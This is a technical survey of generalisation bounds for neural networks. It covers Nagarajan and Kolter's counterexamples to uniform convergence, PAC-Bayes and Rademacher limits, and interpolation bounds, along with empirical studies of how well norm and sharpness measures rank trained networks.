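Each input has K signal features and D noise features, with D much larger than m. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise features are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise in one input is about 32. The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, to increase the label times the score. Its final weights are

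w₁ = 2m·u on the signal features, and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ·(noise of example i) on the noise features.

The signal weights are correct, and the noise weights encode the training sample. The table gives typical values of the margin, which is the label times the score.

| Input | From the signal | From its own memorised noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
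| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise of the other training examples adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000m, this is about 1. A fresh example is then misclassified only when the noise is about four standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so the true error is about 0.00004. The classifier gets every training example right and every noise-negated copy wrong. (The published proof uses more cautious constants and a larger D.)

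A uniform convergence bound still fails here if the analyst excludes a fraction δ of unlucky samples, as such bounds allow, and shrinks the class to the classifiers that the learner outputs on the remaining samples. This is the smallest class that could be of any use. Negating Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so the noise-negated copy of a sample is as likely as the sample itself. With δ = 0.05, a random sample and its negated copy each have at most a 5% chance of being excluded, so the analyst keeps both in at least 90% of draws.

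For nearly all of those draws, the class contains a classifier with a true error of 0.00004 that gets every example in the negated copy wrong. The bound must also hold on the negated copy, so it has to be at least 0.99996. Each classifier has its own bad sample, but the analyst can exclude only one set of samples for all classifiers. To avoid every such pair, the analyst would have to exclude about half of all samples. Allowing the bound to vary between classifiers doesn't help, because nearly every learned classifier has such a bad sample.

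The standard linear bound fails in the same way. The learned weights have length 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the main term 2XW/(γ√m) is 1.9 for every sample size.

The example is artificial in some ways. The number of noise features, D, has to exceed the number of examples, m, and the signal weakens as m grows. If D stays fixed, the true error rises with m, although Nagarajan and Kolter describe a modification that removes this effect. They also prove the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, where D only needs to grow like ln m.

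### Two spheres

Their third example uses a network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and lie on two spheres centred at the origin, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. No feature is pure noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units was trained to separate the classes using 4,096 to 65,536 examples, and its test error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples.

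To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training example straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every example in it. Plots suggest this happens because the decision boundary bulges far enough near a training example to put both spheres on the same side, while near a fresh example it usually passes between them. The argument from the linear example then applies.

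Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data. These fluctuations cover too little of the input space to affect the true error, but they make uniform convergence fail.

The experiment supports this conjecture only in part. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the bad sample perfectly. The effect also weakens if the training set is too large for the network. On MNIST, the difference between the average training and test margins shrank as m^(−0.33) and was well below 10 for large samples. In the linear example the difference stays at 32, so networks trained on MNIST seem to memorise less than the linear classifier.

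### Why PAC-Bayes fails too

The theorem behind PAC-Bayes bounds is two-sided, although the bounds usually appear as upper limits on L(Q). It limits kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)), which is large whenever the two errors are far apart in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their result to two common ways of derandomising.

The margin method, which Neyshabur and colleagues used, gives a bound of at least 1 − 3.5ε when the true error is at most ε. The other method adds the differences between the classifier's error and that of its Gibbs version, on the distribution and on the sample. For this method, the proof shows only that the bound is at least about 0.22. A bound of 0.22 can't explain a true error of 0.00004, but it isn't vacuous, so the paper's description of both methods as nearly vacuous is too strong for this one. The proof also counts the difference on every sample the analyst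 keeps, including the negated copies, so it doesn't cover an argument that measures the difference only on the classifier's own training sample.

Suppose the prior and posterior are Gaussians with standard deviation σ for every weight, with the prior centred at the origin and the posterior at the learned weights. The squared length of the learned weights is 36m, so the divergence is 18m/σ². Ignoring logarithmic terms, the complexity term in the square-root form is then 3/σ for any sample size.

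| σ | Training error of the Gibbs classifier | Complexity term | Bound | True error of the Gibbs classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The bound approaches 0.5 as σ grows but never goes below it, and the small-kl form doesn't go below it either. Noise large enough to make the divergence small enough for a useful bound also hides the signal, because fresh examples have a margin of only 4. The Gibbs classifier is then not much better than a coin toss, so a bound near 0.5 is close to its true error.

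An analyst who knew which features carried the signal could set the noise weights to zero. This classifier would have a margin of 4 on every input and make no errors. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the linear bounds of both theories are about 0.014. The Rademacher bound applies to the classifier itself, and the PAC-Bayes bound applies to a Gibbs classifier around it. Both guarantees are good, but neither applies to the classifier the learner produced.

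The theorem does not apply to Dziugaite and Roy's bound for a noisy network or to the compression bounds, because both cover a modified network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that adding noise, compressing or further optimising the network may suppress its equivalent of the noise weights.

### Does the bound need both directions?

One can certify that a classifier is good by showing that bad classifiers seldom have a low training error. The classifiers in the counterexample instead have a low true error and a high training error on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the counterexample therefore rules out only proofs that a classifier is bad.

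Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to purely one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques are all two-sided in effect and that changing this would be difficult. Rademacher complexity is two-sided because its random signs treat both directions alike, so 2R bounds the average largest gap in either direction. For a class that contains the learner's output on 95% of samples, 2R must be at least about 0.95, even if no classifier in the class has a true error above 0.0001.

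A one-sided bound can't fail in the same way. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) points out that if a learner does well on nearly every sample, the analyst can keep only those samples. Every classifier in the class then has a low true error, so none can have a true error far above its training error. But this argument assumes that the learner generalises, which the bound is supposed to prove.

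In practice, an analyst has to define the class by something measurable, such as the length of the weights. In the linear example, a class defined by length fails even for a one-sided bound. Suppose we reverse the signal weights and keep the noise weights. The length stays the same, so the new classifier is in the same class. The training examples have a margin of −4 + 32 = 28, so the training error is still zero, but new examples have a margin of about −4, and the true error is 0.99996.

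Requiring large margins helps only if the bound is extremely sharp, with almost no slack in its constants. If we set the signal weights to zero and lengthen the noise weights to compensate, the training margin is about 33.9 and the true error is 0.5. A bound based on length and margin would have to certify the classifier with a margin of 36 without also certifying this one, which does no better than chance.

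### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves like the learned one but depends less on the sample. For any surrogate Q, which may be a single predictor or a Gibbs classifier, the average generalisation gap of the learned predictor h splits into three parts:

E[ L(h) − L̂(h) ] = E[ L(h) − L(Q) ] + E[ L(Q) − L̂(Q) ] + E[ L̂(Q) − L̂(h) ]

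Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. In the linear example, the classifier without noise weights is a natural surrogate. It makes no errors on the training sample, so the last part is zero. A direct calculation of how often fresh noise aligns with memorised noise gives 0.00004 for the first part. Nagarajan and Kolter concluded that a bound for this surrogate can't be extended to the original classifier. That is true if the extension also relies on two-sided uniform convergence, but the direct calculation doesn't.

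Finding a surrogate is harder when we don't know which part of the model is noise. Negrea and colleagues give a general method, which is to replace part of the training data with a fresh random draw and retrain. The resulting distribution of classifiers, Q, has the same true error as h on average, so the first part of the sum vanishes. The surrogate may make more errors than h on the original training data, and the last part of the sum is the difference.

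They test this on inputs made of random bits. The learner applies the correct rule except on unseen inputs whose complement, with every bit flipped, is in the training sample, where it errs. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, such an input almost never turns up, so the true error is practically zero. But the complement of the whole sample is as likely as the sample itself, and the learner gets nearly all of it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails. If the surrogate discards 20 of the 100 bits in each training input, their formula limits the average gap to 0.014. Discarding 30 lowers the limit to 0.000013.

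This is a partial defence, which Negrea and colleagues describe as splitting the explanation into a part that uniform convergence supplies and a part that it doesn't. In both examples, the second part is easy because the data distribution is known exactly. For a network trained on photographs, the distribution is unknown, so the difference in true error has to be estimated. The disagreement bounds of Bazinet and colleagues do this with held-out data.

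### Predictors that fit noisy labels exactly

Linear regression with noisy labels is simple enough for exact answers. The loss is now the squared error, and the label noise has variance v, so no predictor has a true error below v. With more features than examples, many weight vectors, called interpolators, fit every noisy label exactly. The shortest interpolator fits all the noise, but under suitable conditions its true error still approaches v as m grows. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

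Zhou and colleagues studied a case with a few signal features and a very large number of weak "junk" features. The junk features absorb the label noise and act like a penalty on the size of the signal weights. Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. Negating the junk features gives an equally likely sample, and if there are no signal features, the learned predictor outputs the negative of each label. Its error on that sample is 4v and its true error is about v, a gap of 3v. The same gap appears with signal features and for many other interpolating algorithms. The largest gap among all weight vectors with norm no greater than the learned one's grows without limit.

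They then restrict the class to predictors with no training error, as the earliest PAC bounds did. Among interpolators at most α times as long as the shortest, the largest true error tends to α²v. An interpolator 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a true error of at most about 1.21v. In this problem, short weights and a perfect fit together guarantee a low error, but neither does alone.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to Gaussian inputs in general. Let T be the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every interpolator of length at most B has a true error of at most about

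B²T/m

This is the square of the standard bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors. When overfitting is benign, the shortest interpolator has length about √(vm/T). Substituting this length for B gives v, the lowest possible error.

This works only if the constant is exactly 1, because a bound of 2B²T/m would stay at twice the true error however much data the learner had. An earlier theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) had the right form for much more general data, but its constant was 200,000·(ln m)³, or about 160 million for 10,000 examples.

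Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduced that constant to 1 for linear regression with Gaussian data. Ignoring smaller terms, every weight vector w in the class satisfies

L(w) ≤ ( √L̂(w) + R )²

Such bounds are called optimistic rates because they improve when the training error is small. If R is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.21 for a predictor with a training error of 1, and at most 0.01 for an interpolator. The theorem also covers predictors that almost fit the data, which matters because training rarely fits labels exactly in practice.

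Negrea and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the shortest interpolator by using a surrogate trained on the same inputs without the label noise. They later corrected an error in the conditions of this result. Koehler and colleagues point out that the surrogate argument doesn't show that short weights are the reason for the low error, or cover other short interpolators.

All the sharp results are for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why tight bounds should require Gaussian data, but they leave the general case open. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier suggests that extending the results to classification would be difficult, because in that example a small loss of margin separates a nearly perfect classifier from one that does no better than chance.

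### Limits on families of bounds

Bartlett and Long proved a different kind of limit, which concerns bounds on the excess error, the true error minus the lowest possible one. They consider any such bound that depends only on the learned predictor, m and δ, and that doesn't get much worse when the sample doubles. If the bound is valid for a broad family of distributions, then for some well-behaved distributions it stays above a positive constant at most sample sizes, even though the excess error of the shortest interpolator shrinks like 1/√m. The result holds however the bound is derived, so it covers both PAC-Bayes and Rademacher bounds of this form.

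The proof compares two situations. In the first, the inputs vary continuously, so a test input never coincides with a training input and the memorised noise adds little to the test error. In the second, all inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the sample. Test inputs then often repeat training inputs, where the predictor reproduces the noise it memorised. On an input that appeared once in training, the expected squared error is 2v instead of v. Bartlett and Long arrange the labels so that the learned predictors have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that depends only on the predictor then also has the same distribution in both, so it must be large in the first situation to hold in the second.

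The results on interpolators avoid this limit because they use the training error. In the second situation, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no predictor can fit the sample exactly. A bound that uses a training error of zero can therefore rule that situation out.

Even a bound that depends on the whole training sample can fail for very flexible models. The same sample and trained network are compatible with the network being right on all other inputs and with it being no better than chance on them. A bound computed from the sample and the network alone has the same value in both cases, so a small value is false in the second case and a large value is loose in the first. Only an assumption about the data or the learning algorithm can make one case less likely than the other. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) studies limits of this kind.

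### Do existing bounds already explain enough?

Andrew Gordon Wilson rejects the idea that deep networks need a new theory of generalisation. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds already explain much of how a model that can fit pure noise still generalises from real data. A countable-hypothesis bound assigns each predictor a prior probability P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor then satisfies

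L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2m) )

As with compression bounds, a very flexible class does no harm if training finds a predictor with a short description. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent complicated functions but favours simple ones that fit the data.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has no short description in this sense. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) makes the bound hold in both directions. For a typical learned classifier, there is a sample as likely as its training sample on which it gets every example wrong. Its bound must therefore be close to 1, which requires ln(1/P(h)) to be about 2m or more. This means that no code fixed in advance can describe such classifiers in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. The signal-only classifier can have a much shorter description, but the resulting guarantee doesn't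 cover the original classifier.

Wilson's case is therefore strongest if a guarantee for a nearby, simpler network, such as compression bounds provide, counts as an explanation.

Nagarajan and Kolter set five conditions for a generalisation bound. It should be small, apply to the network as trained, vary with width and depth as the true error does, rise with the share of random labels, and fall at the observed rate as the sample size grows. In 2019, they found no bound that met all five, and later bounds for unmodified deep networks don't clearly meet them either. The small ones rely on held-out data, and the norm-based ones are still far too large.

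## Do they agree on which trained networks generalise better?

A bound that is far too large to certify a network may still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. To test this, researchers train many networks with different settings, such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate. For each network, they compute a measure taken from a bound, usually without its constants, and compare it with the generalisation gap on test data.

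In the largest test, the spectral measure, which both theories produce, ranked the networks mostly in reverse order of how well they generalised. PAC-Bayes measures of how much noise the weights tolerate did better, as did the path norm, a capacity measure from Rademacher theory. But which of these measures worked depended on which setting was changed, and none worked for every setting.

### Kendall's rank correlation

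Most of these studies use Kendall's coefficient, τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Take four networks:

| Network | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
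| A | 0.05 | 200 |
| B | 0.08 | 100 |
| C | 0.12 | 400 |
| D | 0.20 | 300 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly and two incorrectly (A with B, and C with D), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. When there are no ties, the fraction of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

Dividing every value of the measure by 1,000 would leave τ unchanged, so a vacuous bound can have a perfect τ. Even a perfect τ on the networks tested doesn't guarantee that the measure will rank a new network correctly.

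### Norms and sharpness

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. They compared four norm-based measures, each adjusted for the margin. These included the product of spectral norms and two versions of the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results over all routes. All four measures were larger for networks trained on random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples.

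They also tested sharpness, which is how much the training error can rise when the weights change slightly. The idea is that a solution in a flat region of the training loss should generalise better than one in a narrow valley. Sharpness alone did not reliably predict generalisation, because some networks trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true ones.

PAC-Bayes suggests why. With the usual Gaussian prior centred at zero and posterior centred at the trained weights w, the square-root form splits into

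L(Q) ≤ L̂(w) + [ L̂(Q) − L̂(w) ] + √( ( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / (2m) )

The term in square brackets is the expected sharpness, the average rise in training error when noise of size σ disturbs the weights. A small value tightens the bound only if the weights are also small compared with the noise. Neyshabur and colleagues found that, for the same expected sharpness, networks trained on random labels needed larger weights than networks trained on true labels, so the two quantities together could distinguish them.

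In another experiment, all the networks fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images, but some also had to fit extra images with random labels. Test error rose with the number of extra images, as did the norms and the combined PAC-Bayes measure. Sharpness alone was again a poor predictor of test error.

Neither approach accounted for the effect of width on generalisation. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units could already fit the training data, yet wider networks generalised better. The combined PAC-Bayes measure decreased with width only up to 128 units. The path norm based on squared weights kept decreasing, but its bound also contains the number of hidden units, which cancels the improvement. The spectral measure has the same problem.

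### A test on 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at the same loss each time, because otherwise a measure could score well simply by reflecting how closely each network had fitted the training data.

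A high τ can also be misleading. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, so a measure that detected depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a "granulated" coefficient, Ψ, which is τ calculated within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The same measure would have a Ψ of only 0.11.

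For the PAC-Bayes measure, they found the largest random noise that kept the training error at or below 10%, then divided the length of the weight vector by the size of that noise. The sharpness measure is calculated the same way, but with the worst perturbation instead of a random one. The table shows the main scores. Its last three columns give τ when only one hyperparameter changes.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout |
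|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.762 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.718 | −0.833 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | 0.174 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 |
| PAC-Bayes, random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
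| Sharpness, worst perturbation | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | 0.716 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.148 |
| True gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.657 |

The spectral measure had the wrong sign for all seven hyperparameters. For depth, its score was almost the same as that of a parameter count. This counts against both theories, since the product of spectral norms appears in both 2017 bounds.

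The path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure have similar overall scores but different strengths. The path norm was excellent on depth but nearly useless on learning rate, where the PAC-Bayes measure did well. Their overall scores mean they put about 31% and 35% of pairs in the wrong order. Two measures with these error rates could disagree on anywhere from 4% to 67% of pairs, so similar scores are weak evidence that the measures agree.

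Tighter bounds also did not always rank the networks better. The worst-case bound is always looser than the one with random noise, yet it ranked the networks better. The best measure in the table is only part of a bound, and the complete bound did not improve on the original PAC-Bayes measure. Distance from the initial weights, which helped Dziugaite and Roy get a much smaller bound, ranked networks worse than distance from zero did.

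A measure can also correlate with the gap without affecting it, if one hyperparameter changes both. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure gives about which of two gaps is larger, once up to two hyperparameters are known. Scaled sharpness again did best. The spectral measure ranked above the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure because it tends to be larger when the gap is smaller, and this test ignores the direction of a relationship.

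### The worst case instead of the average

A measure can have a low average error and still fail completely for some changes of setting. If it is right about 95 changes and always wrong about five others, its average error is only 5%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalisation should hold across all the settings it is supposed to explain, so they judge each measure by its worst result.

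They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4. For each setting they trained ten networks from different random seeds, which gives 100 comparisons per pair of settings. They discarded differences in the generalisation gap that were too small to distinguish from noise. They made about 1.6 million comparisons in total, with 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure had at least one change of setting for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

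That is a harsh standard, since one bad case is enough to fail. The results for each kind of change are more informative:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in most cases. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well on some changes, such as 3 to 4 layers, and failed completely on others, such as 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
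- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%. But width hardly affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of settings remained after the noise filter.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did best.

The learning-rate result is nearly the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. The two studies used different ranges of hyperparameters, and most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, so the ranking of measures depends on which networks researchers train. The studies agree more on average performance. The path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well in both, and spectral measures did badly.

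Dziugaite and colleagues also use support vector machines to show that a measure can predict the error without causing it. A standard bound for these classifiers grows with the length of the learned weight vector. On easy data, the vector is short and the error is low. But doubling the weights after training doubles this bound without changing any predictions. The data and the training rule determine the length, so it is a useful predictor only if nobody changes it directly.

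### Sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled

A similar problem affects sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that any minimum of a ReLU network has arbitrarily sharper versions that compute the same function. The smallest example has one hidden unit, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. For positive u, the network's output depends only on the product uv, so u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same function. Adding 0.1 to v raises the output by 10% in the first network and doubles it in the second. If these weights minimise the loss, its curvature in the direction of v is 100 times as large in the second network.

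Combining sharpness with the norm solves part of this problem. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms leaves its predictions unchanged and doubles the noise it tolerates, so the ratio of the norm to the noise stays the same. But in the example with u and v, the unbalanced network has larger weights and tolerates less noise, so its PAC-Bayes bound is worse even though it computes the same function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the combined measure as less affected by rescaling than sharpness alone, but not fully invariant to it.

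*Adaptive* sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. A 10% change to v then has the same effect in both networks, so the difference disappears. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation in modern models. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In fine-tuned image and language models, they found that sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. Sharper models often did better on data from a different distribution.

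Later results are mixed. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness is also unreliable for the language model GPT-2, with a strongly negative correlation under AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) gets better results for fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP by measuring the sharpness of individual layers rather than the whole model.

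Other ways of measuring flatness look more promising. *Flatness After All?* (2025) roughly counts the directions in weight space to which a model's predictions are sensitive, and reports a τ of 0.84 between this count and the generalisation gap. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a measure of sharpness that does not depend on how the weights are scaled, and derives a PAC-Bayes bound from it. This measure predicts generalisation well on MNIST and, except at some learning rates, on CIFAR-10.

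### Two numbers instead of one

Combining sharpness and complexity into a single number may cause part of the problem. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep them separate in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They look only at pairs of networks where one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network still has the larger generalisation gap.

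The size of the perturbation mattered a great deal. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals during training), combining the size of the weights with sharpness measured by tiny perturbations gave the wrong answer in 49.5% of cases, no better than a coin toss. With random perturbations about half the size of each weight, the error rate fell to 3.4%. For a vision transformer trained with AdamW, it fell from 39.8% to 7.0%. Path norms and spectral norms were less consistent as the complexity measure.

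The most reliable complexity measure was the "function norm", the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs. It remained reliable when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures and datasets, while the size of the weights often did not. The exception was a WideResNet without batch normalisation, for which even the function norm had error rates of about 30%.

These figures are not comparable with Kendall's τ, which is computed for a single measure over every pair of networks. This method skips the pairs that sharpness and complexity rank in opposite orders, which may be the hardest ones. The study also measures the gap in loss, not in error rate. A network with large scores incurs a large loss for each confident mistake, so the function norm may partly reflect overconfidence.

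### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask whether a measure stays about the same when the test error does. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, which barely affected the test error. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another, it started near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall.

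They then took several datasets and architectures and compared runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The table shows the factor by which each measure typically differed between two such runs.

| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

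The last figure exaggerates the measure's instability, because small changes in each layer multiply across a deep network. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, taking the fiftieth root of the product would reduce the factor to about 3 without changing how the measure ranks those networks. The comparison therefore depends partly on how one writes each measure. Stability alone is also not enough, as the parameter count shows.

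Reversed trends are harder to dismiss, because rescaling a measure cannot remove them. When Zhang and Louis replaced more and more labels with random ones, the path norm fell at one learning rate and rose at another. The PAC-Bayes measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with the optimiser Adam as the labels got worse, but stayed between 12 and 13 with stochastic gradient descent. It was therefore higher for a network trained on clean labels with stochastic gradient descent than for one trained on corrupted labels with Adam, which wrongly implies that the first would generalise worse. It also gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although these differ greatly in difficulty.

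They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound from Valle-Pérez and Louis that puts the prior on functions instead of weights. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights labels all m training examples correctly. Draw a function h at random from the prior, restricted to functions that fit the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and 1 − η over the draw,

−ln(1 − L(h)) < ( ln(1/p) + ln(m/(δη)) ) / (m − 1)

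Easy data have a larger p and so a smaller bound. Shuffling the pixels of MNIST images shows that the bound changes with the difficulty of the task. For a fully connected network, applying the same shuffle to every image leaves the task unchanged, and the bound stayed at 0.142 with a test error of about 0.03. Independent shuffles for the training and test images destroy the signal, and they raised the test error to about 0.5 and the bound to 0.532.

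Calculating p requires approximating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out the useful features a finite network learns. The bound also depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for two networks that differ only in their optimiser or learning rate, and cannot be used to predict which generalises better.
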